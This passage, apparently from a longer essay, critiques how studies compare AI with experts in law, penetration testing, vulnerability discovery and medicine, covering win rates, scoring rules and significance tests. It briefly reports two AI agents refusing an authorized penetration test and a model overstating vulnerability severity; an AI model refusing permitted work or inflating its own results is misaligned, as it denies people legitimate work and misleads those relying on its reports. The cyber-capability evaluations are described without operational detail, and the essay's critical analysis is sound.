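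### Harm flags and factual errors

Salinas and colleagues report no separate check for factual errors. They asked the judges to weigh doctrinal accuracy along with clarity and usefulness, then rely on their overall judgment. An answer that misstated the law could therefore lose a comparison, be flagged as harmful, or go unpenalized.

Some errors probably slipped through. In trial runs, people who had got used to the task took about 45 seconds on average to make a comparison. That is roughly enough time to read two 90-word answers, but not to look up whether a case held what an answer claims. Professors would spot a mistake about a doctrine they teach every year but might miss a wrong detail in a case they rarely assign.

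The flags still count as evidence. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and they flagged professors' answers more than three times as often as the AIs'. But professors varied widely. The most careful one had 1% of answers flagged, a lower share than either AI, while another had almost 40%.

The professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. Someone could have marked every response to those 24 as right or wrong and reported the accuracy score beside the win rate.

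### What a win rate measures

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work to a person's. It doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it or whether the work is correct. A rate of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the AI's answers were three times as good, or that 75% of them were right.

The judges in this study couldn't declare a tie and were told to follow a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss. As a result, two very different situations can produce the same win rate. In 100 comparisons, the AI might be clearly better in 50 and indistinguishable in the other 50, winning half of those by luck. Or it might be clearly better in 75 and clearly worse in 25. Both give a win rate of 75%, but a student who relied on the second AI would get a clearly worse answer a quarter of the time. Allowing ties, or asking judges how strong their preference is,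 would distinguish the two situations.

The win rate also depends on the opponents. The weakest professor won 3% of comparisons with the AI systems and the strongest won 51%, so a panel of professors like the strongest would have produced a win rate near 50% for the same AI answers. Researchers often account for uneven opponents with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength and predicts the odds of winning from the difference in strength. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1. On this scale, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

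A single scale doesn't fully capture the judges' preferences. They preferred Gemini to NotebookLM in about 60% of direct comparisons, although the two beat the professors almost equally often, which would suggest a split of roughly 52 to 48. Perhaps the judges had different reasons for preferring an AI's answer to a hurried professor's than for preferring one AI's answer to another's.

### Whether longer answers win

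Judges in a blind comparison may reward polish. Salinas and colleagues tried to limit this by prompting both systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally around 90, and never more than 155. They based these limits on sample answers that the professors had written in the first round, not on the answers used in the later comparison. They also told the systems to avoid bullet points and to sound as if they hadn't done research. Before the judging, they lightly standardized the formatting, and Nyarko says they cut disclaimers that revealed an answer came from an AI. They kept friendly openings because many professors used them too.

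Length still mattered more than any other feature of the writing the researchers measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had nearly twice the odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 65%. A confident tone made no clear difference, and answers that were easier to read did slightly worse. So the judges seem to have favored fuller answers rather than smooth, simple prose.

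The measured style features explained only part of the AI's lead. Nyarko thinks the AI's answers were more complete and covered exceptions that the professors left out. Including these exceptions could make an answer better, because a student may need them. But word count and the other features ignore meaning, so they can't distinguish a useful exception from padding.

Yang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of length from that of quality. In their main test, the better documents were usually also longer, so they had the weaker documents rewritten to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. Assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better work was associated with length. If that share held for the whole test, factors other than length would account for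 only about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance.

A share as large as two-thirds should make a buyer suspicious of a win rate when the winning documents are longer. It can't simply be subtracted from the professors' 75%, because their answers were much shorter and the researchers had limited the AI's length. Lawyers may also have a reason to prefer longer documents. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students generally preferred a wordy acknowledgement of debt to a brief one, possibly because it spelled out what the parties wanted and left less to the civil code. But they rated the brief one higher when they believed a person had written it and an AI had written the wordy one, so a comparison with the labels showing would also have measured their reaction to the labels.

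### Whether the professors share a standard

Salinas and colleagues argue that preference reflects more than taste. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, their co-author Sarath Sanga of Yale says they wanted to know whether AI could meet the standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. When a profession has no answer key, its members' considered judgment is the closest substitute.

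That argument requires the judges to share a standard, and one of the paper's tests of this doesn't work. The test compares how often two judges agreed about a pair of answers with a minimum calculated from the share who chose the AI. By the paper's formulas, agreement can never fall below that minimum. For example, four judges are as divided as possible when they split two against two. Two of the six possible pairings of judges then agree, so the panel would pass with 33% agreement against a minimum of zero.

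A more informative baseline is how often two judges would agree if each chose Gemini 76% of the time regardless of the answers, which is 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The professors agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, clearly above that baseline. They agreed on about 68% for questions about cases and statutes and 65% for the other two types, which is hardly above it.

The professors' own results are better evidence that the judges shared some standard, even if they applied it loosely. If judges had followed private tastes, the 16 professors would have won at fairly similar rates, but their win rates ranged from 3% to 51%. Judges also tended to favour the professors whom the other judges rated highly, and those whose own answers did badly were about as likely to do so as those whose answers did well.

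Experts can share a standard that is wrong for the purpose. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* points out that some of the best teaching comes from a professor who rejects the consensus view or withholds a clear answer. Professors would vote for an AI that reliably reproduces the consensus, even though its answers would lack whatever such teaching adds. Salinas and colleagues accept that they measured which answers professors prefer, not whether students learn more from them.

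The two systems date from 2025, so the researchers covered newer ones by having another model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge 42,652 further pairs. Llama-4 Maverick had agreed with the professors' majority about as often as the professor who agreed with it most. It ranked every AI system above the average professor and put Claude Opus 4.7 first. AI judges are known to favour long answers, so the exact order is less reliable than the general result.

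A law firm could run the same kind of test on its own work with fairly little effort. It would set the same length limit for the AI and the firm's lawyers, allow ties, and have someone check every citation and statement of law before the judges vote. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study typically needed 1.9 minutes for each choice, and at that pace one lawyer would finish 150 comparisons in just under five hours.

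## Scoring the search for security flaws

A lawyer's memo has no answer key, and the search for security flaws has only a partial one. When a tester reports a flaw, someone else can usually follow the steps in the report to check whether it is real. But nobody has a complete list of the software's flaws, so nobody knows how many the tester missed.

When nobody knows how many flaws a target contains, evaluators can count true positives and false positives but not false negatives. They can calculate positive predictive value (the share of reports that are valid) but not sensitivity (the share of existing flaws that were found). An AI that reports nine real flaws on a network has done very well if there were ten and badly if there were 500. Most comparisons work around this by having several searchers examine the same target and ranking what they find.

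### Who confirms a flaw and who rates it

A program can confirm some flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects memory errors while software runs. The team at Anthropic had relied on it with an earlier model, and all 112 bugs they reported to Firefox's developers turned out to be real.

Other flaws need human judgment. Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws, employ staff to identify the valid ones. For open-source software, the code's maintainers, often volunteers, do this. They are usually the best judges, because a report can describe the code correctly without identifying a vulnerability, for example if no attacker could reach the faulty part.

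Someone then rates the flaw's severity, typically on a scale from informational to critical. Opinions differ much more on this rating. The finder usually gains from a high one, while a maintainer with a long queue may lean toward a lower one.

### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten people and several AI agents on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They recruited candidates by word of mouth, through professional organizations and calls in security communities, then chose the ten based on a questionnaire. Seven had found publicly recorded flaws in software with thousands of users or more, and one runs a penetration-testing firm.

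Each person received $2,000, whatever they found, for about ten hours of work over four days. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether anyone could have avoided detection.

The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a final module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. They ran two configurations for 16 hours and scored only the first ten hours. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, which mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall.

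| | Total score | Severity points | Complexity points | Valid findings | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 111.4 | 44 | 67.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 54 | 41.2 | 9 | 82% |
| Person 2 | 90.0 | 45 | 45.0 | 8 | 100% |
| Person 4 | 85.8 | 64 | 21.8 | 13 | 100% |
| Average of the ten people | 61.2 | 34.3 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 29 | 24.2 | 6 | 55% |

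The GPT-5 configuration beat five of the ten people, one of them by 0.2 points. The same model beat only two people when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none in a simpler research agent called CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task and a third stalled early. A claim about how GPT-5 compares with penetration testers would therefore mean very little unless it named the software the model ran in.

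### What the scoring rule rewards

Every valid finding earns points for severity: 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. It also earns points for technical complexity, based on two ten-point ratings of how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit. A tester who exploits the flaw gets the sum of the two ratings, while one who only confirms that it exists gets the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. For example, a flaw rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation is worth 10 complexity points to a tester who exploits it and 0.4 to one who only confirms it. Testers lose no points for invalid reports.

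Lin and colleagues rewarded complexity because they wanted to measure skill, and they acknowledge that normal penetration testing favours flaws that are easy to exploit. A client mostly wants to know about dangerous flaws. ARTEMIS still ranks second on severity points alone, but behind Person 4. It ranks third on both complexity and the number of valid findings.

The complexity points helped Person 1, the overall winner, more than they helped ARTEMIS, the AI. Person 1 reported one critical flaw and ARTEMIS reported five, but about a third of Person 1's total came from six low-severity findings, several of which were complicated to find and exploit. Judging by the points, Person 4 confirmed ten flaws, mostly in outdated software, without exploiting them, and so earned very little for complexity.

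It isn't clear whether the professionals knew what would count toward their score. Their written instructions were to work as they normally would, give the client the best value and look for severe flaws first. The agents' instructions began with an order to find, exploit and log every flaw they could. A professional who confirmed a dangerous flaw and moved on lost points for following the instructions.

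ARTEMIS's second place is also fragile. By the paper's own weights, the findings listed for Person 4 are worth 72 severity points, not the 64 used in the ranking. If the list is right, Person 4 scored 93.8, which is 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS. Deducting three points, the value of a medium flaw, for each rejected report would put ARTEMIS third, just behind Person 2. The same deduction would lower the GPT-5 configuration's score to 38.2, putting it ahead of two people instead of five.

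The scores also depend on how the researchers count flaws. The GPT-5 configuration reported the same weakness on two generations of one server controller, and each report earned 14 points. If the researchers had counted the two reports as one flaw, the configuration would have beaten three people. Person 4 also gained points by reporting three outdated versions of the controller separately.

Ratings depend on the report as well as the flaw. Person 1 reported that a university directory was open to anyone and got a low rating. Person 3 reported what looks like the same weakness, showed that it exposed 27,000 users, and got a critical one, worth four times as many severity points. (Person 3 had marked it as merely informational.)

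The better ARTEMIS configuration did better than the average professional on every count in the table except the share of valid reports. This is still good evidence that an AI could match a competent tester on this network for ten hours. It outperformed nine of ten professionals under this scoring rule, but might not have done so under another.

### The better of two configurations

Lin and colleagues publish the scores of both ARTEMIS configurations. Their abstract leads with the better one, as is common in AI evaluations, and then mentions that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version scored below the average human participant, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

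The $60 hourly rate is an average US salary divided by working hours. The participants were paid about $200 an hour, which would make even the more expensive AI configuration look cheap. But the AI's cost excludes the researcher who watched it throughout and the IT employee who monitored the network. A company running an agent on its live systems would probably want both.

Each configuration had only one scored run, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them was luck. If we treat the runs as equally good samples of what ARTEMIS can do, their average score of 74.2 would put it behind three people.

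A less obvious problem, found in the appendix, is that the researchers designed the "v2 scaffold", the second version of the software that directs the models, after studying how Person 2 had worked on this network. If that version is the one that placed second, its design drew on the work of a rival in the same test, whom it beat by only 5.2 points. Testing on a new network would show whether the improvement carries over.

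All the models date from 2025, so a current system would very likely score higher on the same network, regardless of the ranking's weaknesses.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Together the ten people made 69 valid reports, which covered 49 distinct flaws. Most of the people found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. How much the reports overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws everyone missed.

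Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws on a network and a second finds 15, including 6 that the first also found. The second tester has found 30% of the first tester's 20. If the second tester also found 30% of all the flaws on the network, there are about 50 (15 ÷ 0.3). Together the two found 29, so about 21 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

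With more searchers, the useful numbers are how many flaws one person found and how many two people found. In the university study, the two popular flaws account for about 14 of the 69 reports. That leaves 55 reports for 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws must have had a single finder, and at most eight had exactly two. A standard formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, puts the number of undiscovered flaws at roughly the square of the first number divided by twice the second:

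39² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 95

The network therefore probably had 140 or more flaws that testers like these could find. Person 1 found 13, which would be about 9% of them, and ARTEMIS reported nine, or about 6%. The overlap between testers also suggests that many flaws were left. On average, each of the ten people found about four that nobody else did, so an eleventh person would probably have added about four more.

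These estimates are rough. Obvious flaws end up on everyone's list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the searchers have different specialities, their lists overlap too little and the estimated total is too large. The estimate also depends on what the researchers counted as separate flaws.

People and AI seem to be good at finding different flaws. Lin and colleagues report that 80% of the people found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have missed them more because it didn't know where to look than because it lacked the technical ability.

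For a security team, this makes the ranking less important than how many flaws a tool finds that the team's usual testers would miss. A tool that finds five flaws, all of them new, could be more useful than one that finds nine if the testers would have found eight of those anyway. A team can check the overlap by having the tool and the testers examine the same system separately, then comparing the two lists.

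### Contests, simulated networks and bug-bounty rankings

Contest organizers know how many flaws there are to find because they plant them. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2025 contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, in which teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. One human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

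Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69. The first ratio mostly reflects the human baseline, since anyone can enter a contest and many entrants will be beginners. The second is more relevant to a company that employs strong testers. The best AI-assisted teams also worked three to four times faster. Because these teams combined people with AI, the contest provides little evidence about AI working alone. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, which could explain why 17 of the top 25 teams at a larger Hack The Box event in 2026 had AI agents.

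Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test AI alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a route in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, with a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the public version's safeguards.

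This is strong evidence of what the models can do to a network that has security controls but nobody watching it, and of how fast they are improving. It doesn't compare them with people. The AI Security Institute estimated that an expert would need roughly 20 hours for an earlier range with 32 steps, but a human baseline has to be measured. To claim that the AI outperforms experts, someone would have to time experts on the range.

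The security firm Irregular tests models on real software, with set objectives and no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top "elite" class. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty may be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI.

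Bug-bounty rankings come closer to paid work, because the companies that receive the reports decide which ones count. In 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI had reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. Such a ranking is evidence that an AI can produce many reports that companies accept, but not that it is better than a person on a given system, because points accumulate with volume. Software can search hundreds of companies' systems at once, while many people on the platform search in their spare time. A buyer would want to know the points per target, the share of reports rejected, and how many people checked the AI's reports before they were submitted.

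### Flaws in widely used software

The biggest recent claims are based on flaws found in software that millions of people use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Previously unknown flaws are convincing evidence because the model can't have memorized them.

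More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which let outsiders check later that a report existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that it is correct. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the lack of detail a big problem because it amounted to asking for trust.

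Anthropic did have people check samples, and the model's severity ratings looked less reliable as more of those checks came in.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, by April | 198 reports | Same severity as the model in 89%, within one level in 98% |
| Six outside firms, plus Anthropic for a few, by May | 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical | 62% confirmed as high or critical, 28% real but less severe, 9% not valid |
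| Maintainers, by September | Findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the third from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The samples differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Still, if the April figure had held, the firms should have confirmed close to 90% of the ratings in May. If the contractors could see the model's rating, it may have influenced them. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, noted in June that Anthropic had acknowledged the overestimates.

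Mozilla's work with an earlier model had a cleaner arrangement, in which the organization that had to fix the flaws also rated their severity. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two abilities that headlines had merged. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, no suitable benchmark left room for higher scores, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had published. In May 2026, the count was 262% above its 2025 level.

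That spike may partly reflect increased spending, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If organizations suddenly spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even with last year's tools. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the advance in finding flaws was unclear, and that the gains were more likely in fewer false positives and better judgments of which flaws matter.

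The results from curl, a program for transferring data, support this caution. Several AI tools had already examined its code, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding issues than the earlier tools. This is only one program, and an unusually heavily audited one, but this kind of test helps distinguish a tool that searches better from one that was run on a larger budget.

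None of these figures has a matched human baseline. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite researchers, and Anthropic says that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, thought its false positive rate was better than human testers'. These are informed opinions from organizations that saw the work, not measurements of people and AI on the same code with the same budget. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. At the rate Lin and colleagues paid, that would buy about 100 hours of a professional's time, but nobody has reported what a professional would have found in that time.

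The evidence shows that the model finds serious flaws that experts had missed for years. That may be enough for a company to decide whether to scan its own code with the model.

### What invalid reports cost

Lin and colleagues' scoring rule gives an invalid report zero points, but whoever receives it still has to read it, try to reproduce it and explain why it is wrong. The amount of extra work depends on the number of invalid reports for each valid one.

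| Source of the reports | Share valid | Invalid reports per 100 valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, Lin and colleagues | 97% | 3 |
| Claude's open-source findings, checked by outside firms | 94% | 6 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 82% | 22 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 55% | 83 |
| Mythos Preview on curl | 20% (1 of 5) | 400 |

If rejecting a false report takes two hours, reviewers would waste about six hours for every 100 real flaws the professionals find, and about 167 hours for every 100 the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS finds. The curl figure is based on five reports, too few to show what is typical. It is still what one would expect from a well-audited program, because false alarms make up a larger share of reports when few real flaws are left, as also happens with security alerts.

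The sources don't agree on what counts as valid. Epoch AI counts four false positives at curl, while Garrity counts three, plus one bug that wasn't a security problem. The 94% for Claude comes from Anthropic (2026), whose dashboard showed in November that outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 6,009 include duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. These are real flaws, so they belong in a measure of the model's accuracy, but a maintainer who had already read a report of the same flaw would count the duplicate differently.

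Garrity doubted Anthropic's validity rate partly because its public ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That inference is weak, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits and refiles it. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the ledger listed only 202. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates.

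Valid reports also burden maintainers. In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November it had reported 5,087 findings, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside firm's review. If those are valid at the same 94% rate, about 190 are invalid, and volunteers will have to identify them.

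## Testing whether the difference is real

Even with suitable experts, cases and reference answers, an AI can outscore experts by luck. In the emergency study, OpenAI's o1 got 51 of 76 patients right at triage, and the better of the two physicians got 42. The scores would have been different with patients from another fortnight or with another pair of physicians. Cases and experts are separate sources of chance, and adding more of one doesn't remove the variation caused by the other.

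### 51 of 76 against 42 of 76

The AI was right for 67.1% of patients and the physician for 55.3%, a gap of 11.8 percentage points. If they had seen separate groups of 76 patients, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error) would be:

√[(0.671 × 0.329 ÷ 76) + (0.553 × 0.447 ÷ 76)] = 7.8 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap, here from −4 to +27 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of studies. This one includes zero, so the physician might be as good as the AI.

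But the AI and the expert saw the same patients, so this is the wrong calculation. Patients whom both got right, or both got wrong, don't help show which is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the patients on whom one was right and the other wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one if the two were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

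The two totals don't reveal how many disagreements there were. All three splits below are invented, and all three fit the totals.

| Only the AI right | Only the physician right | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 34 | 25 | 0.3 |

Whether a result passes the 5% threshold can also depend on the choice of test. For the split of 15 to 6, a common approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.0495 instead of 0.08. Teams have good reason to choose the test before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever of the two textbook tests gives the answer they prefer.

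Brodeur and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can account for several answers coming from the same patient or physician. The significant differences at the first two stages come from this model. In their earlier preprint, they had called the AI's performance "superhuman" without reporting any significance test for the emergency patients.

The published paper reports how often the results differed in one comparison between two AI models. Of 70 journal cases, o1-preview and GPT-4 did equally well on 48, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. If each model were equally likely to do better on the 22 cases where they differed, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The paper's McNemar test, which scores each answer only as right or wrong, gives p = 0.015. Any study that compares an AI with a person on the same cases could report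 these counts in one line.

### Why two experts can't stand for a profession

The two physicians scored 55.3% and 50.0% at triage. If we treat them as a random sample of similar physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the average of all such physicians runs from 19% to 86%. The range is so wide because two scores give almost no information about how much physicians vary. Testing the same two physicians on 76,000 patients instead of 76 would measure their own ability almost exactly, but we would still know very little about other physicians.

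Nobody seriously thinks the true average is 19%. But it is outside knowledge about doctors that rules this out, not the study.

In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, the physician Kristen Panthagani points out that both doctors practised internal medicine, so headlines saying AI beat emergency doctors misdescribed the comparison. NPR corrected its headline. Adding more internal medicine physicians would have made the result more precise, but it still wouldn't have shown how AI compares with emergency doctors.

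Some researchers overgeneralize from even smaller samples. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared three language models with one mid-career physician and one more senior physician on prenatal diagnosis. All three models beat the mid-career physician, who scored 80%, and the study concluded that such models' medical knowledge had surpassed that of mid-career physicians.

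### Many readers, the same cases

Radiology researchers deal with both sources of chance by having several readers judge the same set of cases, which is called a multi-reader multi-case study. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often recommends this design because readers vary in ability. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones.

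Every reader judges every case in a fully crossed study, while a split-plot study saves time by giving each group of readers its own block of cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions. The readers resemble those who would do the work in practice, don't know how common the disease is in the set, and see the cases in random order. If they read the same case twice, for example with and without a new tool, the readings are often at least a month apart.

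The analysis then treats both readers and cases as samples. Leaving out a smaller term for readers who find different cases hard, the uncertainty in the AI's average lead is roughly:

standard error² = (reader SD² ÷ number of readers) + (case SD² ÷ number of cases)

Suppose readers' true scores have a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 10 points, and the AI's lead varies from case to case with an SD of 40 points.

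| Readers | Cases | 95% margin on the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | ±17 points |
| 2 | 7,600 | ±14 points |
| 20 | 76 | ±10 points |
| 20 | 300 | ±6 points |

With two readers, the margin of error never falls below 14 points, however many cases they read. Real studies also have to estimate the two standard deviations, which widens the margin further when there are few readers. One way to estimate the margin is to draw readers and cases at random from the study, with repeats allowed, recalculate the lead, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results then reflects chance in both which readers and which cases were included.

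Studies that don't give everyone the same cases need more care. In *DALPHIN* (2026), which compared AI with pathologists, each reader judged between 3 and 55 cases. A reader with three cases can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on a right-or-wrong question, so that score shouldn't count as much as one from 55 cases. The researchers assigned cases to non-experts at random, which prevented anyone from deliberately giving them the harder ones.

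### Thousands of judgments from a few people

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* analysed 3,360 diagnoses from 42 physicians, who each diagnosed the same 40 cases twice. A strong physician tends to get many cases right, and most physicians tend to get an easy case right, so treating all 3,360 diagnoses as independent would make the intervals much too narrow. The researchers' model therefore included a separate random effect for each physician, each case and each pairing of the two.

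The same problem arises when a few people do the grading. A standard correction estimates how many independent judgments the clustered ones are worth:

effective number = judgments ÷ [1 + (judgments per grader − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how much more alike one grader's judgments are than those of different graders. The 16 law professors made 2,918 comparisons, about 182 each. If the correlation were only 0.05, these would be equivalent to about 290 independent comparisons, and the margin of error on a 75% win rate would grow from ±1.6 to ±5 points. The result also holds under an even cruder correction that counts each judge once. All 16 preferred the AI overall, and if judges were equally likely to favor either side, all 16 would agree in about one in 33,000 studies.

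Running an AI repeatedly on the same cases also makes the sample look larger than it is. On the five patient-management cases, Brodeur and colleagues first collected one AI answer per case and put its lead over physicians with their usual resources at 49.0 points, with an interval of 31.7 to 66.3. For the published version they collected three answers per case, which gave a lead of 48 points and a narrower interval of 38.3 to 58.5. The extra answers even out the model's variation from run to run, but they don't show how it would do on a sixth case. According to the preprint, the analysis let some cases be harder than others but assumed the AI's lead was the same on all of them. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for a claim about managing patients in general, although the lead is large enough that a much wider interval would still exclude zero.

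### Better, equal or not much worse

A buyer may not need an AI that beats the experts. If it costs much less, it may only have to be about as good. To show that, researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would accept, and then check where the interval falls. A superiority claim needs the whole interval above zero. A non-inferiority claim needs it above minus the margin, and an equivalence claim needs it within the margin on both sides. With a margin of 5 points:

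| Interval for the AI's score minus the experts' | What it supports |
|---|---|
| +2 to +10 | The AI is superior |
| −3 to +9 | The AI is non-inferior, but may not be superior |
| −3 to +3 | The two are equivalent |
| −4 to −1 | The two are equivalent by this margin, but the AI is slightly worse |
| −12 to +14 | Nothing yet |

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) compared an AI with 62 radiologists on 400 shared scans, using the area under the curve (AUC). The researchers decided in advance to test for superiority only if the AI first proved non-inferior with a margin of 0.05. The AI passed both tests, scoring 0.91 against the radiologists' 0.86, a figure given in *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*.

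The study also compared the AI with routine readings, for which radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. Accounts of that result conflict. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the AI did not show non-inferiority. Antoniou, in *Improved Prostate Cancer Diagnosis with AI*, gives a lower limit of −0.04 for the difference in specificity, which would satisfy a margin of −0.05. A hospital should check the full paper before replacing routine readings, because this comparison is closer to its own situation than the one in which the AI outperformed radiologists.

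A worse system can pass a non-inferiority test if the margin is generous. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* accepted a difference of 10%, so it declared an AI with an AUC of 0.91 non-inferior to radiologists with 0.95. The AI would almost certainly have failed with the 0.05 margin from PI-CAI, since the measured shortfall was already 0.04 and the study had only 252 patients. Readers have reason to ask why the researchers chose their margin, and whether they would accept that many extra missed cancers.

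Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that two scores are equal, because a study with very few cases will nearly always find this even when the scores truly differ. *AI in the Hot Seat* compared several language models with early-career physicians on cardiology emergencies. ChatGPT scored 6.7 points higher than the physicians, which the study counted as a real lead. The study described Claude's performance as similar to the physicians' because the measured difference was only 0.15 points. But the interval for that difference ran from −6.7 to +7.0, so Claude could have led the physicians by as much as ChatGPT did, or trailed them by as much.

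*Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the AI is comparable to physicians. The emergency study's paper does the same, but to the AI's disadvantage. On six older diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians with their usual resources, with an interval of −0.4 to +40.9. The results section says it "performed comparably", while the abstract says the AI outperformed physicians in all the experiments. Six cases can't really support either statement.

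### Comparing a curve with single points

Researchers can test an AI at every threshold and plot the results as a curve of sensitivity against false alarm rate. An expert who answers yes or no supplies only one point on that plot. Researchers often average the experts' points and check whether the average falls below the AI's curve. This comparison can make the AI look better than experts who are equally skilled.

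Suppose two radiologists have the same ability as the AI in the 200-scan example. One flags few scans and has 98% specificity and 69% sensitivity. The other flags many and has 70% specificity and 98% sensitivity. With the bell-shaped scores assumed earlier, both points lie on the AI's curve. Their average is 84% on both measures, but the AI's sensitivity at 84% specificity is 94%, so it seems to beat the average radiologist by ten points. This gap appears because the curve bends outward, so the midpoint of any two points on it lies inside the curve. Treating a group of experts as one average reader, as the 200-scan example did for simplicity, can hide the fact that the gap comes from averaging.

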